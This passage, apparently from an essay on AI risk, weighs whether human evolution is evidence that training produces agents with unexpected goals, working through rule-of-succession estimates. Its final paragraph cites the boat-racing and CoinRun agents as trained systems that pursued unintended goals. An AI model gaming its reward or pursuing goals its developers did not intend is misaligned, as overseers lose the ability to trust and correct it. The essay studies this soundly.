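In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir, who expects disaster, offers human evolution as empirical evidence, and Simplicia objects that she had expected evidence about AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy in place of evidence. Both objections are slightly overstated, because one process can provide evidence about another. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two processes are and what we believed beforehand.

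Suppose a forecaster does not know how often processes such as evolution and training produce agents with unexpected goals, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Before considering humans, the forecaster should give a new agent a 50 per cent chance of having unexpected goals. If humans count as one case of agents with unexpected goals, a standard formula called the rule of succession raises that chance to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 67 per cent. If the forecaster had already seen eight agents turn out as expected, the human case would raise the chance only from 10 to about 18 per cent.

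These figures assume that the human case is fully relevant. If the first forecaster thinks there is only a one in ten chance that evolution and training are alike in the necessary way, the estimate should be about 0.1 × 67 + 0.9 × 50, or just under 52 per cent, which is barely above the original 50. So most of the disagreement between Pope and his critics is about how relevant human evolution is to training, and they can't resolve it by repeating the observation that humans like ice cream.

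Other species don't add much independent evidence, because natural selection produced them too. And no one can rerun human evolution to see how often it leads to the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that if evolution restarted from around the level of jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values again.

Trained agents are better evidence than humans that training can have this effect. The boat-racing and CoinRun agents are directly relevant because they learned through training, and researchers can change such an agent's training and measure the difference. Humans add an example of agents clever enough to invent new ways of satisfying their desires, which neither of those game-playing agents could do. More capable AI agents can now devise methods their developers didn't foresee, so researchers can increasingly study this kind of invention in trained agents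 too.
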